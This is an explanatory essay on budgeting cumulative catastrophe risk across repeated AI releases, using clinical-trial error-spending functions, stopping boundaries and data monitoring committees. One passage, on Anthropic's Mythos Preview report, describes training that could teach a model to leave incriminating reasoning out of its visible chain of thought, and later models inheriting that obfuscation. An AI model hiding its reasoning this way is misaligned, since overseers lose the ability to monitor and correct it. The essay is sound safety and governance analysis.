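# Budgeting cumulative risk across repeated AI training runs, evaluations and deployments

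## How small risks add up, and what a budget can limit

A cumulative risk budget is a limit, set in advance, on the total risk that a series of decisions may create. Clinical trials and nuclear regulation already use such limits. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, make many risky decisions in a row. A lab trains a model, tests it, uses it internally and releases it, and by then it has usually started on the next one. Each step carries some chance of serious harm, and a chance that looks acceptable for one step may be too high when repeated over a dozen steps.

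*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes starting a large training run and releasing a model as "go/no-go decisions" in which a company necessarily accepts some risk. Its example is a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with a system's help. The paper found that labs had defined dangerous capabilities but did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Such a limit is a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability of a stated harm that a lab or regulator is willing to accept over a stated period. The period matters because a tolerance for a single release does not limit how many releases will follow.

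### The arithmetic of repeated releases

Suppose a lab plans ten releases, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, where "catastrophe" stands for whatever harm the tolerance names. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance of getting through all of them safely is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90.4%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 9.6%. For n releases with probability p each, the formula is

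1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and it climbs quickly: fifty such releases give about 39%, and a hundred give 63%.

Adding up the ten chances gives 10%, slightly more than the exact figure. Mathematicians call this sum the union bound, and the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed it, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The sum counts each possible future once for every catastrophe in it, so it can overcount but never undercount. The chance reaches the full 10% only if no two catastrophes can occur together, for instance because the first one would end the series. If all ten releases would fail or succeed together, the chance is 1%.

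The total also depends on what the 1% means. If it is the chance of catastrophe at each release given that none has happened before, the total is 9.6% however the risks are related, because the chances of surviving each step multiply. If it is the chance estimated for each release separately at the start, the total can be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

Successive models from one lab are not independent. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to the code that computes its training rewards. The error affected about 8% of the episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such exposure could teach a model to leave incriminating reasoning out of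 its text, though Anthropic was uncertain how much it had changed the final model. Models are also linked because Anthropic trains new ones partly on transcripts from earlier ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, pointed out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the error went unnoticed for a long time and that later models could partially inherit obfuscated reasoning through such transcripts.

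Models from different companies also share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third that random guessing would produce. Agreement was higher when the two models shared a developer, and when both were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors become more similar as capability rises, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is. Wrong answers to exam questions are very different from catastrophes, so these figures can't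 be used to estimate how correlated catastrophes would be, but they do make independence a poor default assumption.

Dependence between releases changes the total risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lab's training method has a hidden flaw, and that each release has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the flaw exists and no chance otherwise. Before the first release, each of them has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten releases is about 6.5%, lower than if the risks were independent. All of that risk comes from the case where the flaw exists, in which the chance over ten releases is 65%. The estimates also change as evidence comes in. If the lab discovers the flaw after its third release, the fourth has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the original division of the budget is useless. Ten releases without a catastrophe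 would reduce the probability of a flaw only from 10% to about 4%.

A lab can run the same sum backwards to set a budget. If it will tolerate a total risk of 5% over ten decisions, it can allow each one 0.5%. Assuming independence would raise that share only to 0.51%, so for small probabilities the lab gives up almost nothing by using the union bound, which doesn't require independence. It gives up more when failures strongly overlap. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), which describes a method for releasing software features in phases, avoids the union bound on the grounds that it leads to overly conservative schedules.

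The shares need not be equal. A lab could set aside 2% for one major release and a third of a percent for each of nine smaller ones, as long as it fixes the division before it sees the results (clinical trials do this with a rule called an error-spending function). Either way, the lab is assuming it will make only ten decisions, because the budget has nothing left for an eleventh.

### Error budgets and harm budgets

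A lab can observe a model's test results but not a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, so much of the statistical work on repeated decisions concerns mistakes in testing. A false certification means declaring an unacceptable model, update or deployment acceptable. The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false certification in a series of tests.

This rate compounds in the same way as the risk of catastrophe. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) considers AI agents that analyse data and are updated repeatedly. If every proposed version is unacceptable and each has a probability η of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes in G updates is 1 − (1 − η)^G. With η at 5%, that chance reaches 64% after twenty updates. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang,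 Wu and Qian (2026) simulated 100 harmful candidate models and applied a test with a 5% error rate to each. Releasing any candidate that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by 100, the union bound again, reduced this to 3.0%.

A budget can limit cumulative risk only if developers must show that a model is safe before releasing it. Zhang and colleagues compare two release rules. The first releases a model unless the data show harm, and the second releases it only if the data show that any decline in performance stays within a set tolerance. Noisy evaluation makes the first rule easier to pass. In one simulation with 32 separate areas of performance, one of them slightly beyond tolerance, the first rule approved the harmful model in 99.7% of trials. The second approved it in 2.6%, within its 5% target. A lab that reports only that its tests found nothing alarming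 has not stated a false-certification rate, so it has no figure to count against a budget.

An error budget limits the total probability that a series of tests wrongly passes something unacceptable, while a harm budget limits the total probability or amount of harm. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a harm budget. They define risk as expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability, then cap it and divide the cap among an AI system's data, hardware and models. The method in *Balancing Risk and Reward* also limits harm, in this case losses during a software release. The company sets a maximum cumulative loss and the probability it will accept of exceeding it, and may hold back part of the allowance for later stages.

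Harm does not always rise with the number of errors. An error budget counts every false certification equally, whether the model is a nuisance or could kill people. Harm can also build up without using any of the error budget. Zhang and colleagues note that a test that tolerates a small decline at each release permits a long series of small declines. With a tolerance of two percentage points, a model could be twenty points below the original after ten releases, even if every decision was correct.

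### From a passed test to a catastrophe

Three probabilities connect the two kinds of budget. For one model put forward for release,

P(catastrophe) = P(unsafe) × P(passes the tests, given unsafe) × P(catastrophe, given an unsafe release)

where "unsafe" means able to cause the catastrophe in the use intended for it, so that safe models add nothing to the total. Take values of 20%, 5% and 10%. Of 1,000 such models, 200 are unsafe, 10 of those pass, and one causes a catastrophe. The risk is 0.1% per model, and over ten models the union bound puts it at no more than 1%.

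The false-pass rate, 5% in this example, is the part that a testing programme controls. Holding it steady does not hold the product steady:

| Chance that the model is unsafe | False-pass rate | Chance that an unsafe release ends in catastrophe | Risk per model | Ceiling over ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 60% | 5% | 10% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% | 5% |
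| 60% | 5% | 50% | 1.5% | 15% |

The tests are equally good in the top and bottom rows, but the risk is fifteen times higher in the bottom row. To bring the risk back to 0.1%, the lab would need a false-pass rate of about 0.33%.

With a 5% false-pass rate, the share of released models that are unsafe can be above or below 5%, depending on how many candidates are unsafe. Suppose that nine in ten safe models pass. If 20% of candidates are unsafe, about 1.4% of released models are unsafe; if 60% are, the share rises to 7.7%. Zhang and colleagues note the same limit on their own guarantee. It describes how often the procedure errs in the long run, and does not give the probability that a particular model is safe or a bound that holds among released models only.

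Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview splits risk slightly differently, into the chance that a model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released. It still rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the model was much more capable and worked with more autonomy, which outweighed the improvement in alignment.

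Many methods concentrate on test errors, probably because a lab can set a false-pass rate through the design of the test, while the other two probabilities call for judgement about the world. Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates still highly unreliable, with little data from past incidents, so they recommend that the estimates inform decisions but not determine them. The false-pass rate has weaknesses too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on statistical certificates for AI agents, warns against treating such certificates as unconditional safety claims, because they depend on modelling assumptions that audits do not test. Shared blind spots are another weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, which is a problem for any lab that uses its current model to grade the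 next.

### What counts as one decision

A risk budget divided among ten decisions needs a rule for what counts as a decision. Public release is the obvious unit to count, but exposure begins earlier. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) calls for a risk assessment before deployment and reassessment afterwards, since a developer may retrain a released model or give it new tools. It adds that even internal use of a highly capable model could require its own evaluation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its own staff before a small group of customers, and later acknowledged that it was not aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. A count that began with outside customers would have missed that period.

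Training runs and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training) complicate the count further. A lab that tests thirty checkpoints and releases only one has still had thirty chances of a false pass. Retesting after a failure raises the same problem. Under the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, a model that is repaired after failing counts as a new attempt and needs either new data or a sequential design declared beforehand. A lab that repairs and retests until something passes, but records only the last test, understates its errors.

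EU and California law use different units to regulate AI development. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the EU treats the large pre-training run and everything the provider does to the model afterwards as one lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says that another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the law. In California, an analysis of bill SB 53 for the state legislature describes a duty to publish a transparency report before deploying a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. It also describes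 a separate duty on large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The reporting duty is now in effect, according to the National Law Review.

In one year, a lab might complete one pre-training run, build three substantially different versions from it, and take each through internal use, limited access and general release. Under the EU's interpretation, these are all one model. California would require three transparency reports, and counting each expansion of access separately would give nine decisions. Neither law sets a risk allowance per model or report, but if a regulator allowed 0.5% for each unit counted, the total allowance for the year would be 0.5%, 1.5% or 4.5%, depending on the unit.

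If a budget allows a fixed amount of risk per decision, splitting one decision into several raises the total risk allowed. Merging decisions has a different drawback, because later changes can be approved on the basis of an earlier test. Fixing the total first removes the incentive to split decisions. Koessler and colleagues give an example from American rocket launches, where regulators once applied a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the previous combined total of 90 in a million.

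Another option is to count time instead of decisions, as aviation does with flight-hours and a proposed monthly cap on existential risk would do for AI. This requires a rule for assigning each risk to a period. Koessler and colleagues observe that a twelve-month window would suit the business cycle but leave out a biological weapon that took several years to develop, even if a model released within the window had helped.

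### Comparing one budget with another

The fields that have tried to limit cumulative risk use very different mathematics, so it helps to ask the same three questions of each: what does the budget limit, who keeps the count, and what happens when the budget is used up? A budget may limit false certifications, expected harm or the probability of a named disaster, and the three-factor formula shows how much each leaves uncontrolled. Who keeps the count matters because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, a company that must stay under a threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators verify the figures or require outside assessors.

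Exhausting a budget can have a wide range of consequences. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the existing model stays in place if a candidate fails certification. Koessler and colleagues list milder responses to a crossed threshold, such as running further evaluations or notifying the board of directors, and stronger ones, such as a regulator's veto.

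## Clinical trials: dividing the error rate among interim looks

Clinical trials have used formal error budgets since the 1970s. A large trial can take years, and researchers rarely wait until the end to check whether a treatment works, because a drug that is plainly saving lives should also go to patients in the comparison group. According to *Interim analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994), the Greenberg Report of 1967, an American review of how to run large medical studies, set out the principle that no trial should last longer than needed to establish a benefit. Researchers therefore plan interim analyses, or looks at the data partway through a study. Each look is another chance to declare a useless treatment effective, and the error budget limits the total probability of that mistake.

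### Why repeated looks raise the error rate

Researchers running a trial try to reject a null hypothesis, which for a new drug is usually that the drug works no better than the alternative. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the hypothesis when p falls below 0.05. They often express the same result as a z-score, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce). A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

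A single test at the 5% level gives a useless drug a 5% chance of a false positive. Five equally spaced looks, each at that level, raise the chance to about 14%. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated such probabilities for binomial, normal and exponential data in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). The formula for repeated releases gives 22.6% for five independent tests. The figure for a trial is lower because the looks share data. The fifth look includes every patient from the fourth, so the two results have a correlation of about 0.89 and tend to be false positives together.

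Early results are also unstable. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which both treatments succeed 30% of the time. With 143 patients in each group, treatment had succeeded for 45 patients in one group and 29 in the other, which gave a p-value of 0.042. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but because the groups were much larger, the p-value was 0.212. Researchers who stopped at the first significant result would have announced an effect that did not exist.

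Klim McPherson, who co-wrote the 1969 paper, explained the problem to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts the note's main example, in which ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. The union bound would have required 0.5% at each look, so accounting for the shared data roughly doubles the error allowed at each look. The same problem arises when companies compare two versions of a web page. In an example from Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, running a significance test after every observation raises the error rate from 5% to 26.1%.

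Methods for testing as data arrive go back to Abraham Wald, who developed them for industrial quality control during the Second World War. After each observation, Wald's sequential probability ratio test divides the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another. Testing stops when this ratio rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one. Limits of 19 and 1/19 keep the false positive and false negative rates each near 5%. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) traces today's group sequential trials back to Wald's work. In these trials, researchers look at the data only a few times, after each new batch.

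### Three sets of thresholds

Group sequential designs keep the overall error rate at 5% by demanding stronger evidence at some or all of the looks. The three best-known sets of thresholds carry the names of the statisticians who proposed them. For five equally spaced looks they are as follows, with the z-score first and the approximate p-value in brackets:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
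|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 2 | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.0012) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 3 | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.0085) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 4 | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 5 (final) | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) | 1.96 (0.05) |

Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every look, which makes early stopping relatively easy. A z-score of 2.5 at the first look would end the trial under this rule but not under either of the others. However, the rule also makes the final analysis stricter than in a trial with only one analysis. A final p-value of 0.03 would count as a success in that trial but as a failure under Pocock's rule.

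O'Brien and Fleming's rule makes early stopping very hard and leaves the final test almost unchanged. Each threshold is 2.04 times the square root of 5/k, where k is the number of the look. The rule requires few extra patients because the last threshold is close to 1.96. DeMets and Lan give several reasons for caution early in a trial: the first patients may not resemble later ones, few deaths or other events have occurred, and random assignment may not yet have balanced the two groups.

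Haybittle and Peto's rule, the simplest, requires p below 0.001 at every interim look and keeps the usual 0.05 at the end, so readers can interpret the final result in the ordinary way. The total error rate slightly exceeds the 5% budget, but with four interim looks the union bound limits it to 5.4%.

The choice of stopping rule affects the size of a trial as well as its length. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, as if it had used different stopping rules with two interim looks. An O'Brien–Fleming-type rule needed 702 patients and a Pocock-type rule needed 838, about 19% more. These are maximum sizes, and a trial that stops early will use fewer patients.

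### Spending error as information arrives

The original Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming rules require researchers to fix the number of looks in advance and space them equally, but real committees don't meet that way. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial tested propranolol in 3,837 patients and planned seven reviews with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds. At the sixth review, the test statistic was 2.82 against a threshold of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early. As DeMets and Lan describe, critics later noted that the reviews had followed the calendar, so the number of deaths between them varied. It was also unclear which thresholds would have applied if the monitoring board had added a meeting.

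This experience led to a more flexible method, which Lan and DeMets (1983) proposed in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*. Researchers fix only an error-spending function, a rule for how much of the error budget the trial may have used by each point. The information fraction, t, measures the trial's progress as the information collected so far divided by the total expected at the end. In a trial that compares averages, t is the number of patients observed divided by the target number. In a trial that measures survival, t is approximately the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end, because the information comes from deaths.

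The function starts at zero when t = 0 and reaches the full budget, α, when t = 1. The two standard versions are

Pocock type: α(t) = α · ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The constant z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α/2, so the second formula equals α when t = 1.

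The second formula comes from the mathematics of random walks. If a drug has no effect, its z-score multiplied by √t behaves like a random walk that starts at zero, and O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds become a horizontal line above zero. A walk that touches the line is equally likely to finish above or below it, so the chance of having touched it by time t is 2 − 2Φ(z/√t), twice the chance of being above it at time t.

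Pocock's rule has no such exact counterpart. Lan and DeMets point out that with continuous monitoring from the beginning, a random path would be certain to cross any constant z-score threshold. They chose the logarithmic formula because it is simple and gives similar thresholds in practice. For five looks, its thresholds are between 2.39 and 2.44, compared with Pocock's constant 2.41. The formula spends 62% of the budget by the halfway point, while the O'Brien–Fleming type spends about 6% of a 2.5% budget by then. Lan and DeMets also considered spending in proportion to t, which falls between the two.

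### A schedule with a look added late

Suppose researchers plan a trial of 1,000 patients, with one interim look at 500 and a final analysis at the end. They allow a 2.5% chance of falsely finding a benefit, half the conventional 5%, because they are counting errors in one direction only. They choose the O'Brien–Fleming type of function, for which z is 2.24.

At 500 patients, t is 0.5 and the function allows 0.153% of error. The treatment must reach a z-score of 2.96 for the trial to stop, and it does not. Recruitment then slows, and the researchers add a look at 750 patients. The schedule becomes:

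| Patients | t | Error allowed so far | Newly available | z-score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.153% | 0.153% | 2.96 |
| 750 (added) | 0.75 | 0.965% | 0.812% | 2.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 2.500% | 1.535% | 2.01 |

The second threshold is 2.36, the z-score at which a useless drug would have a 0.812% chance of staying below 2.96 at the first look and then exceeding the new threshold at the second. A single test at 750 patients with that threshold would have a higher error rate, 0.92%, because it would include some useless drugs that had already crossed at 500 patients, which the budget counts only at the first look. Standard software computes the threshold by numerical integration.

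The added look raises the final threshold only slightly, from 1.97 to 2.01. The threshold at 500 patients does not change, because each threshold depends only on the function, the current look and the looks already taken. Researchers therefore never need to know how many looks remain, and the number and timing of looks may change during a trial.

With the Pocock type of function, the same trial could have spent 1.55% by the halfway point, and a z-score of 2.16 would have stopped it. The shape of the function also affected whether a trial in Brazil stopped early. That trial tested thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a clot, in stroke patients, and planned looks after 25%, 50% and 75% of its 690 participants had completed follow-up. Ciolino and colleagues report that its rule required p below 0.0125 at the first look. The result after 174 patients was p = 0.004, so the trial stopped. With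 the O'Brien–Fleming type of function, it could have spent only about 0.0007% at that look and would have continued. Stopping seems to have been right, since the final analysis of all 221 patients enrolled before the trial stopped gave almost the same estimate and stronger evidence.

### What the flexibility depends on

Researchers may move a look for reasons such as slow recruitment or a committee's availability, but not because of the results. If they see a z-score just short of the threshold and schedule another look a week later, they choose the moment when a false positive is most likely. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) calls this inappropriate. It recommends that sponsors set a target number of looks, an approximate schedule, and rules for changing them that don't depend on the estimated effect. One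 acceptable rule would be to look every six months and add looks if enrolment falls well behind a stated target.

DeMets and Lan are less worried about abuse. They cite work showing that someone who tried as hard as possible to exploit a spending function could double the error rate. But with the functions trials commonly use, even deliberately timing the looks added no more error than could reasonably occur by accident. In their own research, more than doubling the frequency of looks in response to a strong trend had very little effect. Still, the FDA's safeguards add little burden, and they spare a regulator from judging the researchers' motives.

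The method also depends on the total amount of information planned, because t is a fraction of that total. If the trial in the example ended at 800 patients instead of 1,000, t would be only 0.8 and the function would have released 1.22% of error, less than half the budget. If the researchers wanted to continue to 1,250 patients after a final analysis at 1,000, they would have no error left to spend. Researchers don't need to know the total exactly. DeMets and Lan suggest estimating it, or using the share of the planned calendar time that has passed. Either way, someone has to say in advance when the study will end. Sponsors do this whenever they set a target number of patients or deaths, but it is much harder for an AI lab with no planned last model.

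### Stopping for futility and for harm

Trials also stop for futility, when a treatment is unlikely to prove effective. A common measure is conditional power, the probability of a significant result at the end of the trial given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining patients. According to Ciolino and colleagues, statisticians typically treat a value below 10% or 20% as a sign of futility.

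Stopping a trial for futility can't produce a false positive, since no treatment is approved, but it can produce a false negative, in which researchers give up on a treatment that works. Trials can therefore keep a second budget for false negatives, with its own spending function. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* calls the two functions alpha-spending, for efficacy, and beta-spending, for futility. The two can have different shapes. *An introduction to group sequential methods* (2023) gives an example in which the efficacy threshold resembles Pocock's and the futility threshold resembles O'Brien and Fleming's, which makes it easier to stop early for efficacy than for futility.

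The SHINE trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke used both kinds of threshold. It was planned with 1,400 patients and four interim looks, and could stop for futility if the p-value was at least 0.949 at the first look, 0.896 at the second, 0.652 at the third or 0.293 at the fourth. The threshold fell as fewer patients remained who could change the result. The trial stopped after the fourth look, with 1,151 patients enrolled. About 20.5% of patients under intensive control had a good outcome, compared with 21.6% under standard care.

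SHINE's futility rule was nonbinding, which means that the researchers could overrule it. A binding rule allows a slightly lower threshold for efficacy, because some useless treatments are certain to be stopped early. But the error guarantee then holds only if the trial stops when it meets the rule. The FDA warns that it will probably treat a trial that continues past a binding futility rule as a failure, whatever its final result. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, generally recommends nonbinding rules, since the decision to stop may also depend on safety data and other outcomes.

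Stopping for harm needs its own boundary. Lan and DeMets note that when a trial compares a treatment with a placebo, nobody is interested in proving the treatment harmful, so stopping for harm should require weaker evidence than declaring a benefit. They also mention a rule under which researchers would consider stopping once a positive conclusion became unlikely. Harm can appear very early, as it did in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The trial stopped with less than 10% of the expected events recorded because the drugs were unexpectedly harmful. Its spending function was similar to the O'Brien–Fleming type but less conservative at the start.

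A trial that stops early for benefit has fewer patients and less follow-up in which to detect side effects. The draft E20 guideline says that there is usually a limit on how early interim analyses should take place, and that some trials, such as those of preventive vaccines, may not be able to have them. Early stopping also exaggerates the benefit, because a trial is most likely to cross its threshold when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. Researchers therefore need to adjust the estimate. Similarly, an AI lab that ended its safety tests at the first good result would have little evidence about rare failures and too favourable an estimate of common ones.

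### Reversing the null hypothesis for safety decisions

In a drug trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug is ineffective, so the burden of proof is on the manufacturer. A small or badly run trial usually fails to show that the drug works. If a lab copies the method but tests the null hypothesis that "this model causes no harm", the burden moves to whoever suspects a problem. The lab then releases the model unless the data show harm, a rule that Zhang and colleagues found too lenient.

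For a safety decision, the null hypothesis should be that the model is unacceptable. A false positive then means certifying an unacceptable model, and weak data count against release. Similarly, when researchers run a drug trial to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one, their null hypothesis is that it is worse by more than a stated margin.

Suppose a lab considers a model unacceptable if it takes a certain dangerous action in 1% or more of test tasks. The lab runs 50 tasks and sees no failures. This is very weak evidence that the model is acceptable, because a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass all 50 tasks 60.5% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times). To bring the chance of certifying an unacceptable model below 2.5%, the lab needs 368 tasks without a failure. The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that the model behaves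 in tests as it would in use.

A spending function can divide this error among several looks. Suppose the lab plans 1,000 tasks and an interim look after 500. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.66% chance of getting through the first 500 without a failure. A Pocock-type function allows 1.55% of error by that point, so the lab could certify a model that had no failures. An O'Brien–Fleming-type function allows only 0.153%, so the lab would have to run all 1,000 tasks even if the model had no failures in the first 500. The model could then fail up to three of the 1,000 tasks and still pass.

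Reversing the hypothesis also changes what the other boundaries mean. Stopping for futility means giving up on a model that is unlikely to pass, and stopping for harm means withdrawing it as soon as something alarming appears. Neither can cause a false certification, so a lab can reject a model at any look, for any reason, without using its error budget, although retesting a repaired model does use it.

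A spending function of this kind covers repeated looks at one model. Separate models don't share test data as looks within a trial do, so a lab can't rely on that overlap to keep ten models within 2.5% in total. Under the union bound, it could allow each model 0.25%. With a single look at each model, the number of tasks each must complete without a failure would then rise from 368 to 597.

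## Data monitoring committees: who may stop a trial, and why

A stopping boundary marks a result as extreme, but people still have to check the data and decide what to do. In large trials, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the accumulating results and advises whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The committee is independent because people who design and run a trial are rarely objective about its early results. The Greenberg Report of 1967 introduced the idea.

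FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is the most recent official description of these committees. FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026, and it will eventually replace guidance from 2006. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, but FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness.

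### How a committee works

The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, usually appoints the committee's members. Most are doctors in the relevant field or experts in running trials, and at least one is a statistician. Apart from their fee, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. Strong views about the treatment can also disqualify a candidate. The FDA acknowledges that an overly strict definition of independence would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have often worked with people involved in the trial before.

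A written charter sets out which questions the committee will answer, what it may recommend, when it will meet and what data it will see. All members should agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter should also bar the committee from redesigning the trial after seeing the results. Otherwise, members could choose a new goal that the treatment had already met by chance.

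Meetings have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators can discuss recruitment, dropouts and late data with the committee. In the closed session, the members compare the results of the treatment and control groups, and only the statistician who prepared the comparison joins them. Everyone else stays blind to how the groups compare.

A sponsor that knew its drug was failing might run the trial differently or change the analysis. A sponsor that hasn't seen the interim results can also change its trial if another trial reveals a new side effect, without raising the suspicion that those results prompted the change.

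Most often, the committee recommends that the trial continue as designed, from which the sponsor learns almost nothing about the results. It may instead recommend a lower dose, a new warning to participants, a pause in enrolment or an end to the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision, but FDA recommends that sponsors report all safety-related recommendations to the agency, and it may request the committee's records after the trial ends. A sponsor that overrules its committee therefore can't count on keeping the disagreement private.

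### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Patients with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack have about four times the usual death rate. In the 1980s, doctors increasingly prescribed drugs that suppressed these heartbeats, assuming this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, compared three of the drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) with a placebo. The investigators planned to test only for a benefit.

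The committee changed that plan in March 1987, three months before enrolment began, as DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The committee cut the permitted chance of falsely finding a benefit from 5% to 2.5% and added a boundary for harm at the same level. It called the harm boundary advisory because its members wanted to keep their discretion.

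The first results, in September 1988, covered 1,147 patients. Three patients in group X had died suddenly, compared with 19 in group Y. The committee had chosen to see coded tables, so it did not know which group was taking the drugs. It could have broken the code, but the 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected by the end of the trial. It made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months.

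In hindsight, these counts had already crossed the harm boundary. But the clinics had not yet reported every death, and the complete figures for that date would not have crossed it. The table gives a rough z-score for each count, which is the difference between the two groups' deaths divided by the square root of their total. This works because the groups were about the same size, so if the drugs had no effect, each death was equally likely to occur in either group.

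| Sudden deaths | Placebo | Drugs | Rough z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, as the committee saw them | 3 | 19 | 3.4 |
| September 1988, with late reports added | 10 | 22 | 2.1 |
| April 1989, encainide and flecainide only | 9 | 33 | 3.7 |

In late January 1989, the centre that handled the data told the sponsor that the gap had widened, and on 13 February the sponsor's staff saw unblinded tables. Under today's guidance, they generally would not see such tables. The committee learned of the results in a conference call on 2 March. It unblinded the treatment groups, asked for a check that the treatment labels were correct, and had the clinics searched for unreported deaths.

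By the committee's April meeting, the combined results for all three drugs had crossed the harm boundary. Most of the deaths were among patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or their matching placebos, of whom 56 had died of any cause on the drugs and 22 on placebo. The committee recommended dropping both drugs and told the sponsor the same day. It kept moricizine in the trial because few patients taking it had died and the early results slightly favoured it. The 42 sudden deaths in the last row of the table were about 10% of the 425 the investigators had originally expected, or 14% of a later estimate of 300.

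The boundary gave the committee grounds to act, but its members used their judgement to decide when to stop and which drugs to drop. Waiting in September was defensible because the data were incomplete, although patients took harmful drugs for another seven months. DeMets and Friedman conclude that a trial needs its committee and a fast data system before it starts.

The decision on moricizine depended even more on judgement. In the first trial, all patients took active drugs during an initial period, while doctors looked for one that suppressed their irregular heartbeats. The death rate in this period seemed high, but without a placebo group nobody could tell whether the drugs were the cause. The redesigned trial therefore randomly assigned patients to moricizine or placebo for the first two weeks.

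By April 1991, there had been 12 sudden deaths on moricizine in those two weeks and three on placebo. The difference had not crossed the harm boundary, and the committee let the trial continue for three months. By July, there had been 15 deaths on moricizine and three on placebo, and the chance that the main trial would show a benefit had fallen below 10%. The committee then recommended stopping the trial.

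### The Women's Health Initiative

In one Women's Health Initiative trial, 8,506 women aged 50 to 79 received oestrogen and progestin, and 8,102 received a placebo. The researchers hoped the hormones would prevent heart disease but feared they would cause breast cancer, so the committee needed a rule for weighing one disease against the other.

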